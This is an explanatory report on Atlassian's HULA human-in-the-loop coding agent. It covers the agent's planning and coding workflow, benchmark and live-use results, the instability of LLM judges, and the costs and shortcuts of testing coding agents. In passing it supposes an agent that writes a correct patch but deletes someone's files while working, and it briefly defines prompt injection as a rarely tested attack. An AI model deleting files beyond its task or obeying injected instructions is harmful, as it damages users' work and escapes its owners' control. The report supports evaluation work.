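# Human-in-the-loop software development agents: the cost of testing, the variability of LLM judges, and where human oversight helps

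## What is a human-in-the-loop software agent, and what problems did deploying one reveal?

A software agent, or coding agent, is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, using tools to read, edit and run code. It starts from a description of a bug or a wanted feature, looks for the relevant files, and proposes a set of code changes for the task, called a patch. With a human in the loop, a person reviews, corrects or approves the agent's work before it goes further. Some tools stop for approval after every stage, while others work alone until they have a finished change to review.

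Companies that build such agents need to know whether a new version is better than the last one, but this is hard to determine. A well-documented case comes from Atlassian, which sells Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks, and Bitbucket, which stores their code. Atlassian's more than 12,000 engineers submitted over 950,000 pull requests in 2024. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that other engineers review before anyone merges it into the project.

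In July 2024 the company began rolling out an agent called HULA to its own staff. The name is short for "human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents" (an LLM is a large language model). *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the first results. A two-page follow-up with the same main title (Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems the team had in measuring the system. Unit tests cost too much, and scores from an LLM judge varied too much to show small improvements.

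### From task to pull request

HULA has two automated agents, a planner and a coder, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count the engineer as the third agent. The planner and the coder share the task description and the code repository but do not communicate with each other, and the engineer guides both.

An engineer starts by picking a task in Jira and specifying its repository. In *Introducing HULA*, Atlassian's own account, the engineer chooses a simple task. The planner receives only the task's title and description, so a one-line note that makes sense to a colleague who was at the meeting may give the model very little information. The engineer can add acceptance criteria, example code or anything else that helps to the description.

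Next, in the planning stage, the planner lists potentially relevant files, which the engineer can review, change and confirm. The planner then writes a plan describing how each file should change, such as "Add tests for the add_subfigure method". The engineer can rewrite the entry for any file, or give further instructions and have the planner regenerate the whole plan. Code generation starts only after the engineer approves the plan.

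In the coding stage, the coder writes the changes file by file. HULA then runs them through validation tools such as compilers, which reject code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and linters, which flag bad style and likely mistakes. The coder revises the code in response until it passes or the attempts run out. These checks catch malformed code but don't establish whether the code does what the task asked for. The engineer reads the result to judge that and can send it back with new instructions.

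If the engineer is satisfied with the changes, HULA turns them into a pull request on Bitbucket, which colleagues review like any other. The engineer can also move the generated code to a separate branch (a working copy of the project) and fix it by hand first. Code written by HULA therefore passes at least two human checks, the engineer's and the code review, before it reaches the product.

### Scoring the agent without the human

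Before the rollout, the team ran an offline evaluation, which uses stored tasks and no users. Offline evaluation needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. For coding agents, that rule is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as specified on chosen inputs. To run them, somebody has to set up an execution environment with the right versions of the programming language and the project's libraries, along with any services the project needs.

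The benchmark was SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that project maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept the 2,294 tasks in which the project installed and ran without errors and at least one test went from failing to passing.

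The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the tests. Its patch must make the previously failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which every designated test passes. The reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task, averages 32.8 changed lines across 1.7 files.

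Some of these tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests accepted only one particular solution. So OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified, which HULA's team used.

They also wanted to know how HULA would do on Atlassian's own work, so they sampled 369 completed Jira tasks from 94 repositories, in more than ten programming languages. The tasks had no usable unit tests, but each had a reference patch, so the obvious substitute for testing was to measure how closely HULA's patch resembled it. Asking people to compare the patches would have been very expensive. Existing similarity software could process only 512 tokens (the word fragments in which models count text), while the median reference patch in the internal set was 1,275 tokens long.

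The team chose an LLM judge, a language model that scores pieces of work. They gave GPT-4 the task, HULA's code and the human-written code, and it graded how similar the two pieces of code were on a scale of 1 to 4. A 1 meant no similarity and a 2 meant weak similarity, while the labels for 3 and 4 barely differ. The team counted both 3 and 4 as high similarity, which put the cutoff between 2 and 3.

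| Measure | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Atlassian's internal tasks (369) |
|---|---|---|
| HULA completed the workflow | 97% | 100% |
| Share of the correct files found, average per task | 86% | 30% |
| Tasks with exactly the correct files | 84% | 15% |
| Tasks on which all tests passed | 31% | no tests |
| Tasks with code highly similar to the human's | 45% | 30% |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues define the measure behind the 45% and the 30% as a share of tasks, though they sometimes call these figures an "average similarity score". The judge gave HULA's code a 3 or a 4 on 45% of the benchmark tasks.

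The table also shows that the judge found high similarity on 45% of the benchmark tasks, but HULA's code passed the tests on only 31%. So on at least 14% of the tasks, or about 70 of the 500, the judge rated the code as highly similar to the human's even though it failed the tests. The figures don't show whether the judge was too generous or the tests too strict, but code can clearly resemble a correct answer without passing its tests. For the internal tasks, the team had only the similarity ratings.

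The drop from one column to the other is large, especially in finding the right files. The internal tasks were harder in several ways. Their descriptions had a median length of 75 tokens, against 295 on the benchmark, and their human solutions were nearly six times as long as those on the benchmark. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues particularly suspect the short descriptions, because Atlassian's teams share much of what they know in meetings and chats and write little of it down. The variety of languages and repositories may matter just as much, but the comparison wasn't designed to separate these causes.

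These scores are all out of date. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. HULA's 31% on the Verified set was about level with the sixth-ranked entry on the public leaderboard in September 2024. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score because of flawed tests and because models had seen solutions in training. The low scores of 2024 don't show what agents can do today, but how the team arrived at them, and the trouble they had in doing so, are still relevant.

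### What happened when engineers used it

Offline evaluation scores HULA without human involvement, even though the system is designed to work with a human. The team therefore ran an online evaluation, which observes real users at work. After a two-week trial with 45 engineers, they opened HULA to 260 people in early July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. Over two months, engineers tried it on 663 tasks.

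| Step | Tasks | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer raised a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

Overall, about 8% of the tasks led to merged code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues call this a success, and perhaps it was for an early system used on real work, but that depends largely on how one interprets the fifth row. In that row, HULA had produced code for 376 tasks, and engineers took only 95 of them further.

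The counting rule matters here. If an engineer did not go on to the next step, the team recorded a drop-out, whatever the reason. An engineer who found the code useless and closed the window counts the same as one who read it, saw how to solve the problem and typed a better version by hand. Someone who was merely trying out a new button would count that way too. The measure also rests on clicks on HULA's own control for raising a pull request, and it is unclear how the team treated engineers who took the generated code into a branch and carried on from there. So 25% is a count of how often engineers followed the official path. As an estimate of how often the code was any use, it could be well off, most likely on the low side. (What the pattern implies about where oversight pays is a separate matter.)

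The engineers also chose which tasks to give HULA. It was available on more than 22,000 eligible tasks during the rollout, and they used it on roughly 3% of them. They presumably picked tasks that looked suitable, so HULA would probably have done worse on a random sample. In offline tests on stored internal tasks, HULA completed the workflow every time, but in live use about one request in five never produced a plan.

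In September 2024 the team invited 146 people who had used HULA on at least one task to take a survey, and 109 responded. Nearly all were software engineers, and 71% had four or more years of industry experience. They were most satisfied with HULA's choice of files. 71% agreed that the files it identified were relevant to the task, and 62% agreed that they would have used the same files themselves. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description.

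That last figure seems to conflict with the 82% approval rate. The two groups are different, and engineers could edit a plan before approving it, which may explain part of the gap. Approving a doubtful plan to see what code it produces also takes little effort. Whatever the explanation, approval is weak evidence that a plan was right.

Of the respondents, 61% found the code easy to understand and modify, and 33% agreed that it solved the task accurately. Two thirds disagreed that the change was complete, and 54% disagreed that it was free of defects and met requirements such as speed and security. Asked to describe the benefits in their own words, respondents most often mentioned saved time and effort (24 responses), followed by help with simple tasks (18). The most common complaint was code that did the wrong thing (25), followed by incomplete changes (17). Fourteen people found it hard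 work to write descriptions detailed enough for HULA. Another common frustration was that the workflow made it difficult to return to an earlier stage once they could see from the code what was wrong with the plan.

The survey covered only people who had used HULA long enough to get code from it. It left out those who gave up at the planning stage, so satisfaction among everyone who tried the tool was probably lower than reported.

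### The two problems

By the follow-up, HULA's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 31% (about 155 tasks) to 37.2% (about 186). Pasuksmit and colleagues had relied on the benchmark's tests as a guardrail in early development, and in the follow-up they listed three complaints about them.

One problem with testing was the labour of building a set of tasks with tests attached, and a Jira task often has no single test that corresponds to it. Another was that a test result is only pass or fail, which doesn't show how close a failed patch was to passing. Running the tests also took time and money, because the team had to set up complicated environments and execute a lot of code. The earlier paper made much the same case, with more emphasis on the people who must prepare tests and a working environment for every pull request in every language. It also repeated the old caution that tests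 can reveal defects but never prove their absence.

The follow-up's summary mentions only the "high computational costs" of testing, which unfortunately leaves out labour. A company can buy more machines, but writing good tests for thousands of past tasks in ten languages takes engineers who know the code and have other work to do. Neither paper gives either cost in hours or dollars, so the claim that testing was too expensive rests on the team's own experience. The claim is quite believable, but it doesn't show at what price testing would have become worthwhile.

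The LLM judge was meant to avoid this problem, because it needs no project setup and runs fast. By 2025 the team was using both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o as judges, on the same four-point scale, and based its conclusions about new versions of HULA on their scores. The team had checked the judge in two ways before trusting it.

The first check compared the judge's grades with those of software engineers, who graded the similarity of the code on 203 randomly chosen Jira tasks. The correlation was 0.7. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in perfect step, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. If 0.7 is the usual Pearson coefficient (the type is not specified), the judge's grades account for about half of the variation in the human grades, since 0.7 squared is 0.49.

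That correlation is respectable, but a correlation doesn't show whether one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. If a judge graded every patch one point above the engineers, ignoring the top of the scale, where scores can't go any higher, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs. Yet every patch they had given a 2 would move into the "high similarity" group. Correlation is therefore not quite the right statistic for a score that depends entirely on the border between 2 and 3. It would also help to know how well two engineers agree with each other on the same patch, which neither paper reports.

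The team also compared the judge with the unit tests on the 500 Verified tasks, and here they reported an F1 score of 0.67. F1 applies to yes-or-no predictions. Treat a "high similarity" verdict as a prediction that the patch will pass its tests. Precision is then the share of predicted passes that really pass, and recall is the share of real passes that the judge predicted. F1 combines the two:

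F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It reaches 1 only when both are perfect, and a low value of either drags it down.

The paper gives no breakdown of the 0.67 F1 score, but the 2024 figures allow a rough reconstruction, assuming the proportions had not changed much. If 155 patches pass their tests and the judge rates 225 highly similar, an F1 of 0.67 means that about 127 patches fall in both groups. The judge would have approved 82% of the working patches, but 98 of the 225 it approved, more than four in ten, would have failed their tests.

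A judge that approves every patch provides a baseline for the LLM judge. With 155 of 500 patches passing, it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.47. At the later resolve rate of 37.2%, its F1 would be 0.54. The LLM judge's F1 of 0.67 is higher, though by less than the figure alone might suggest. Its verdicts provide useful information about whether code works, but they are far from being able to replace tests.

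A rough judge could still be good enough for comparing two versions of HULA if it was rough in the same way each time. The second problem was that the judge's results fluctuated, so Pasuksmit and colleagues could not reliably assess improvements of 1 to 2%. They had already grouped the four grades into two to dampen the effect. Grouping hides any movement between 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4, but a patch that gets a 2 on one reading and a 3 on the next still changes group.

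On a set the size of the 369 internal tasks, a gain of 1 to 2% is four to seven tasks. A handful of borderline patches passing or failing by chance will produce a change of that size, or cancel one. After the large early improvements, most of a team's gains are this small, and they come from changes such as rewording an instruction to the model or altering how the planner searches for files. If the team cannot detect these gains, it will discard some changes that help and keep some that do harm.

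The follow-up does not report how large the fluctuation was or how often the judge changed its verdict on an identical patch. It does report that 38.5% of tasks in the internal evaluation set reached high similarity, compared with 30% in 2024. The difference may well reflect progress, but the follow-up does not state whether the set of tasks was the same, and a second judge model had been added in the meantime.

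To address the cost of testing, Pasuksmit and colleagues proposed research into generating unit tests automatically, so that computing power could go to tests relevant to the company's own work. They suggested that more tests would also allow a finer score, such as reporting that a patch passed half of the available tests. On SWE-bench, however, the average task has about 121 tests, and only about nine of them fail before the fix. On those averages, a patch that changes nothing would pass more than 90% of the tests. A graded score would therefore have to count the tests relevant to the task separately from those that check existing behaviour.

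For the judge, they called for a more stable and deterministic evaluation framework, made specifically for human-in-the-loop agents and able to cover qualities beyond correctness and similarity. They did not sketch what it might look like. Determinism may also not be the right goal, because a deterministic judge could still give the same wrong grade every time.

### What Atlassian has published since

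Atlassian has published much more, but it does not appear to have repeated the 2024 funnel or released a measurement of how much its judge's scores vary. The study closest to the HULA papers is *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025), which compared HULA's code with human code on 144 internal tasks, using eight automatic measures such as length, share of comments and number of decision paths. The differences were negligible to small. HULA's files were somewhat longer and scored slightly worse on a standard maintainability index. The researchers removed all human feedback to keep the comparison fair, so the result again concerns the agent alone. These measures are also only a proxy for how easily a person can read the code.

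HULA had produced about 900 merged pull requests by the time Atlassian published its account of the system. The company's current agent is called Rovo Dev. In 2025 Atlassian reported that its command-line version resolved 41.98% of the full SWE-bench, then the highest score on that leaderboard. This score cannot be compared with HULA's 37.2% on the Verified set, because the full set of 2,294 tasks includes the ones that the Verified set was designed to exclude.

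More recent work has moved towards measuring effects on live projects. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool that comments on pull requests. Atlassian reports that, over a year's use in more than 1,900 repositories, development cycles were 30.8% faster and people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments. These results concern code review, and the drop in human comments could mean that the tool had already caught the problems or that people were looking less closely.

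Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) examined Rovo Dev as a whole, using data from 3,400 repositories belonging to 2,500 customers. The company matched repositories that had adopted the agent with similar ones that had not, and found that adopters merged 19% more pull requests per month. Matching is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the teams, such as adopters having a busy quarter ahead. The number of pull requests is also weak evidence of their quality, which Atlassian acknowledges it does not yet measure rigorously.

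Meanwhile, the human's role in the product has been changing. Every paid Jira plan now includes a coding agent that takes a well-defined task and returns a pull request ready for review. Woollacott (September 2026) reported in *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows* that Atlassian had gone further with "agentic loops", which work through a team's backlog of Jira tasks and turn them into pull requests. According to Atlassian, Rovo Dev in Jira still does not merge its own draft pull requests and hands them back to the team for review.

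## Why does it cost so much to test a coding agent?

Atlassian's team found unit tests too expensive to rely on but didn't publish what they cost. Other researchers have since measured most of the costs. Getting a project's tests to run now costs a dollar or two in model fees when the setup succeeds. Engineers' time is probably the largest expense at the start, and after that most of the money goes to running the agent repeatedly.

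### Testing the code and testing the agent

"Testing a coding agent" can mean running unit tests on the code the agent wrote, as SWE-bench does. It can also mean testing how the agent behaved: which tools it called, whether it asked before running a risky command, and whether a recent change to its instructions made it worse. An agent could write a correct patch and still fail a behaviour test because it deleted someone's files while working.

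An ordinary unit test needs only one run, because the same input should always give the same output. An agent can give different outputs for the same input. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lists three reasons why an agent's failures are hard to reproduce: the model's output varies, the agent's tools read files and services that change, and a run has so many steps that a second attempt rarely follows the same path.

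Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, expresses the difference in symbols. A conventional test checks that f(x) = y, meaning that input x produces exactly the output y. A test of an agent has to check something closer to

P[f(x) satisfies φ] ≥ θ

where φ is a requirement, such as "never edits files outside the project", and θ is the lowest acceptable success rate, say 95%. One run can't establish a success rate. A single failure may be bad luck and a single pass good luck, so the tester has to repeat the task, and after too few repeats the only honest verdict is "inconclusive".

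There is also often more than one correct way for an agent to behave. One agent may sensibly read the existing tests first, while another goes straight to the source code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore proposes a fixed set of cases that a team reruns whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. Someone still has to define the constraints, and the team then checks each run for violations and ignores differences in wording.

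Repetition matters for tests of code too. The unit tests may be consistent, but the agent writes a different patch each time, so its resolve rate varies from run to run.

### A formula for the bill

For a benchmark that scores an agent with unit tests, the cost has three parts:

Cost = (repositories × environment cost) + (tasks × test-writing cost) + (tasks × runs × (agent cost + test execution cost))

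A team pays for the first two parts when it builds the benchmark, and for the third every time it tests whether a new version of the agent is better.

The split is not exact, because environments need upkeep. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that a team has to maintain a working image (a packaged copy of the environment) for every repository and release, which they call a "recurring engineering tax". Counting by repository also somewhat underestimates the number of environments needed, because a project's dependencies change over the years. A task from 2023 may not run in an environment built for the 2026 version. For a benchmark of old tasks, the number of environments can approach the number of tasks.

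### Building the environments

Agents can now do much of this work. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that installs a project's dependencies, compiles it, works out how to run its tests and writes a small program to read the results. It built 78% of the projects, at an average of about $1.70 each in model fees. Outside Python, the averages ranged from $1.23 for Java to $2.68 for C and C++. Python averaged $0.66, but those runs used a ready-made program for reading the results. People checked 100 builds that the system had approved and found two incomplete.

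Other systems have done worse. In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), models configured 17% to 38% of repositories, and a run took roughly 24 to 44 hours. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports working environments for 37% to 52% of 54 scientific repositories, at an average of $0.02 to $0.75 per attempt. These rates are not comparable because the studies used different repositories and definitions of success, and the *EnvAgent* figures come from fairly old models such as GPT-4.1. A better model helps a lot. Li and colleagues raised their success rate on 152 tasks from 79% to 91% by switching to Claude Sonnet 5. *RAT* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of more than 2,500 repositories, reports an agent that configures environments better than human experts.

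Model fees don't include hardware. Li and colleagues ran three large Linux servers and three Windows machines for 30 days. Even so, the cost of building environments seems to have fallen more than any other testing cost since Atlassian's team complained about it.

### Getting the tests

A working environment is of little use without a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Li and colleagues searched for such tests, starting with 8,100 reported issues and their pull requests in languages other than Python.

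| Stage | Tasks left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Issues with linked pull requests | 8,100 | |
| Description judged reliable by a model | 3,320 | 41% |
| Project built | 2,698 | 81% |
| Tests run and results readable | 2,418 | 90% |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | 1,077 | 45% |

In the last row, the system had everything running for 2,418 tasks, but more than half of them had no usable test. Most of the missing tests were probably never written. The system may have missed some, but on established benchmarks, where people had already confirmed that such tests existed, it found them in about 92% of the cases that reached this stage.

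If a failed attempt costs about as much as a successful one, each of the 1,077 usable tasks cost a little over $5 in model fees. That is cheap, but the method only collects tests that developers had already written, so it leaves out every task that nobody tested. Those tasks may differ from the rest. To include them, a company has to pay someone to write tests for changes made months ago, often by a colleague who has since moved to another team.

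Even checking existing tests takes a lot of work. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, engineers did about ten reviews for every task it kept. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on a survey of deployed agents and 20 detailed case studies, describes two teams that spent months collecting and labelling data for their test sets. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, before they built shared software for the job, setting up somebody else's benchmark could take one person a week.

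### Running the agent again and again

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and each step calls a model at least once. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the cost of running three recent models through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in June 2026. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose 517 tasks involve images, cost up to $2,270. On Commit0, a set of only 54 long tasks, the cost ranged from $64 to $674 depending on the model.

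Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed costs from the same leaderboard, where a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, or $3.26 per task. The cheapest configuration cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive $32, a 400-fold difference due to model prices and the design of the software around the model. The leaderboard mostly ran each configuration only once, so its results show little about how much scores would change on a second run.

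Testing also takes time. A single benchmark could take weeks if its tasks were run one after another. Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of rented machines, but they had to build their own system to manage them.

Running tests also adds to the cost. Lin and colleagues note that a full test suite can take from several minutes to hours. Agents also run tests while they work, before anyone scores the result. In 7,745 published records of agents attempting SWE-bench tasks, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. When the researchers stopped one agent, Claude Code, from running project code, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. A good part of an agent's cost therefore comes from running code and reading the output.

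### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to test an agent on 369 tasks, the size of Atlassian's internal set. Building an environment for each task costs $1.70, Li and colleagues' average, ignoring failed builds. Running the agent costs $1.52 per task, based on the $760 that Shi and colleagues list for GPT-5.5 on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For writing tests, two hours per task by an engineer who costs $100 an hour seems a reasonable guess. The team tries 20 versions of its agent over a development cycle and runs each version five times.

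| Part of the bill | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Environments, once | 369 × $1.70 | $627 |
| Writing tests, once | 369 × $200 | $73,800 |
| Agent, one pass | 369 × $1.52 | $561 |
| Agent, 20 versions run five times each | 36,900 × $1.52 | $56,088 |

This leaves out the machines that run the tests. At 25 cents per run, they would add about $9,200 over the cycle.

The guess about labour matters a great deal. If half the tasks already have good tests, the labour line drops by half. The agent's price matters just as much. At Ndzomga's median of $3.26 per task, the last line rises to about $120,000. Company tasks may well cost more than benchmark tasks, because Atlassian's tasks needed much longer solutions.

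Still, a single pass costs about as much as a few hours of an engineer's time, so model fees alone would hardly be prohibitive for a company of Atlassian's size at 2026 prices. The labour of preparing tests and the cost of repeating the testing for every small change are more plausible obstacles.

Some published estimates are much higher. Bhardwaj calculates that one check for regressions (changes that make a system worse) would cost $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and an assumed price of $5 to $15 per run for complex work. At $1.52 per run, those 5,000 runs would cost $7,600. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run. Any estimate of the cost of testing agents depends heavily on how long the agent works on each task.

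### Why company code is harder

The environment figures above come from public projects. Li and colleagues used only repositories with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, where outsiders routinely download the code and try to run it. Build failures in these repositories give some idea of what would go wrong elsewhere. In C and C++ projects, 61% of failed builds ran out of time or memory. About 10% of failed C# builds, and a slightly smaller share of failed Go builds, needed a database or another service running alongside the code. Some projects also needed a key to an outside service to run their tests.

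Such obstacles are probably more common inside a company. A payments program may depend on an internal login system, a customer database and three other teams' services, none of which exist outside the company's network. To test a change, someone has to run copies of them or write stand-ins that give plausible replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations as usually having many repositories that depend on one another, several languages with separate tools, and access rules that prevent any single account from reaching everything. The builds and tests are often too slow or too incomplete to run in full on every change.

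A company also can't easily budget for testing, because nobody knows in advance what an environment will cost or whether a given task has tests that cover the change (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*). SWE-bench avoids the problem by keeping only the tasks where the environment and tests worked. A company that wants to know how an agent performs on its own work can't discard the other tasks so freely.

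Many of those tasks don't correspond to a single test. A request such as "Make the settings page less confusing" may lead to four pull requests, and every existing test may pass both before and after them. Other tasks have several good solutions, and a test written for the solution in the repository's history can reject the others.

### How developers test behaviour in practice

The code around an agent's model, called the harness, is ordinary software. It supplies the model with files, carries out its tool calls and enforces its permissions. Developers can test the harness cheaply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to record what happens during a run, replace the model with fixed replies and check that the harness responds correctly. Such a test gives the same result every time and needs no model calls, but it can't show whether the real model would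 have made a sensible choice.

Even this cheaper testing is patchy. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, most of them for coding, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of those lines. When the researchers planted small faults in the code, the tests caught 34% of them. The best project's tests caught 71% and the worst under 4%. Xiong and colleagues link this gap to the difficulty of setting up realistic conditions for each test, and model fees can't explain it. The researchers' test generator found 122 bugs in these agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper appeared.

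Tests of the model's decisions are less common than conventional software tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87% of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only half. Only eight projects tested for attacks such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is one of the better examples, and its tests include checks on whether the model chooses the expected sequence of tools. The review recorded whether such tests existed but not how well they worked, and it couldn't include anything that developers keep private.

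Teams that have put agents into use rely heavily on people to evaluate them. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods had humans check the output, while 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Of the 20 case studies, 15 had no benchmark and depended on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. The sample covers many kinds of agents, including those used in insurance and customer service. Coding teams are better off than most, because they can use compilers and test suites to find out quickly when something has broken.

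Like everyone else, they still face the expense of model changes. A newer model can break an agent that worked well with the old one, so one team in the case studies kept running old models alongside their replacements. Teams also don't always choose when to upgrade. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone, so a team may have to pay for another round of tests even though it hasn't changed its own agent.

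## How can testing be made cheaper, and what is lost?

The two large costs in the worked example were $73,800 for writing tests and about $56,000 for running the agent repeatedly. Most published ideas for saving money aim to reduce the running costs. A team can run fewer tasks, get more information from each run, or have the agent execute less code while it works. Atlassian's team proposed generating the tests automatically, which would reduce the larger cost.

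### Running fewer tasks

Many benchmark tasks are of little use for comparing agents. If every agent solves a task, or none does, running it again won't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the remaining tasks ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the full set. On the 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, 21 tasks were enough, which saved a median of $94.50 per agent.

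Before the method can be used, five to ten agents must attempt every task. It also preserves agents' rankings much better than their scores. For agents built on an unfamiliar harness, the best reduced sets of tasks explained 65% of the variation in scores on the full set, compared with 90% in the easiest case.

Even a random selection of tasks can work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.932 with those from the full benchmarks, at an estimated 82% lower cost. But a team draws only one sample, and in Ndzomga's data the correlation for a single sample could be as low as 0.54.

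These studies rank many different agents, some far better than others. HULA's team needed to compare two versions of the same agent that might differ by only a point or two. A small set of tasks could be enough to rank thirty models correctly but not to show which of those two versions is better.

*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) directly addresses how to compare versions. It starts from published results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original programming tasks. The results cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with nearly every task run four times per combination.

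1. Resample the runs. For one task, pick one of the four runs at random for each combination, as if nobody had run the task more than once. Calculate the correlation between these single results and the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. Do this 10,000 times.
2. Rank the tasks. For each task, take the fifth percentile of its 10,000 correlations, which is the value that 95% of them exceed. A task ranks high only if a single run of it almost always tracks the full score.
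3. Calibrate the results. Passing half the tests may be a strong result on one task and a weak one on another. For each task, fit a straight line, score = α + βx, that converts the result x into an estimate of the full-benchmark score. Average the estimates, giving more weight to tasks whose line fits well.
4. Choose tasks within a budget. Go down the ranking and take every task that still fits. With $0.65 to spend per pass, Conn took the first seven tasks, skipped the next 17 as too expensive, and added the 25th.

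The chosen tasks and the scoring rules then stay fixed while the agent changes.

Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a fifth-percentile correlation of 0.50, and only two exceeded 0.70. For most tasks, a single run is therefore weak evidence of how good an agent is.

A few good tasks can still reveal a large difference. Conn calculated that nine tasks, run once each, should be enough to tell apart two models that were 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. That would cost $113, compared with $3,064 for the published runs. Running each task once instead of four times cuts the cost about fourfold, and using fewer tasks accounts for the rest of the saving. However, this is a projection from old data, and a 20-point gap is at least ten times what HULA's team was trying to detect.

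The case study is more informative about small changes. Conn used eight tasks to revise the instructions in Agent Layer, Conn's open-source tool for coordinating coding agents. Thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 in total.

| | First version | Adopted version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one pass | $4.18 | $1.75 | 0.008 |
| Calibrated score | 36.5% | 42.4% | 0.326 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. The cost fell on all eight tasks. If each task had been equally likely to become cheaper or more expensive, all eight would have moved in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, so the cost saving is convincing. The evidence for a gain in score is not convincing, because a difference of that size would turn up about one time in three without any real improvement.

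The estimated standard error of the score difference was 5.9 points, as large as the gain itself. By the usual 5% standard, the score would have had to rise by about 12 points to count as significant. When Conn ran the plain model twice without changing anything, it scored 20.4% and then 14.8%. So eight tasks can show that an agent's cost has halved, but they can't show that its success rate has risen by 2%. (How many runs that would take is a question of statistical power, which a later section works out.)

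Conn also did not check whether the ranking beats a random choice of tasks at the same cost. The published results transferred poorly to the case study's harness, where the plain model scored 21 points above the prediction and cost about two and a half times as much. Because the 13 rounds used the same eight tasks, some of the improvement may apply only to those tasks. Conn also reports a useful result from testing that cost $27.86. With its reasoning effort raised one level and none of Agent Layer's instructions, the same model scored 45.5% for $1.34, which was better and cheaper than the version Conn adopted.

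Testers can also keep all the tasks but stop runs early. In one run described by Shi and colleagues, the agent made the correct fix at step 23, then spent 22 more steps checking it. Their EarlyEval software is trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark and stops a new run once it can predict the result with enough confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the number of steps by 26% and changed an agent's measured resolve rate by 1.1 points on average. More aggressive settings cut steps by 63% but changed the resolve rate by 4.1 points. Even the smaller error is about the size of the improvements that HULA's team wanted to see. The error would matter less if it affected both versions of an agent equally, but it might well not do so when the harness changes, because the predictions were less reliable for harnesses missing from the training data.

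### Giving partial credit

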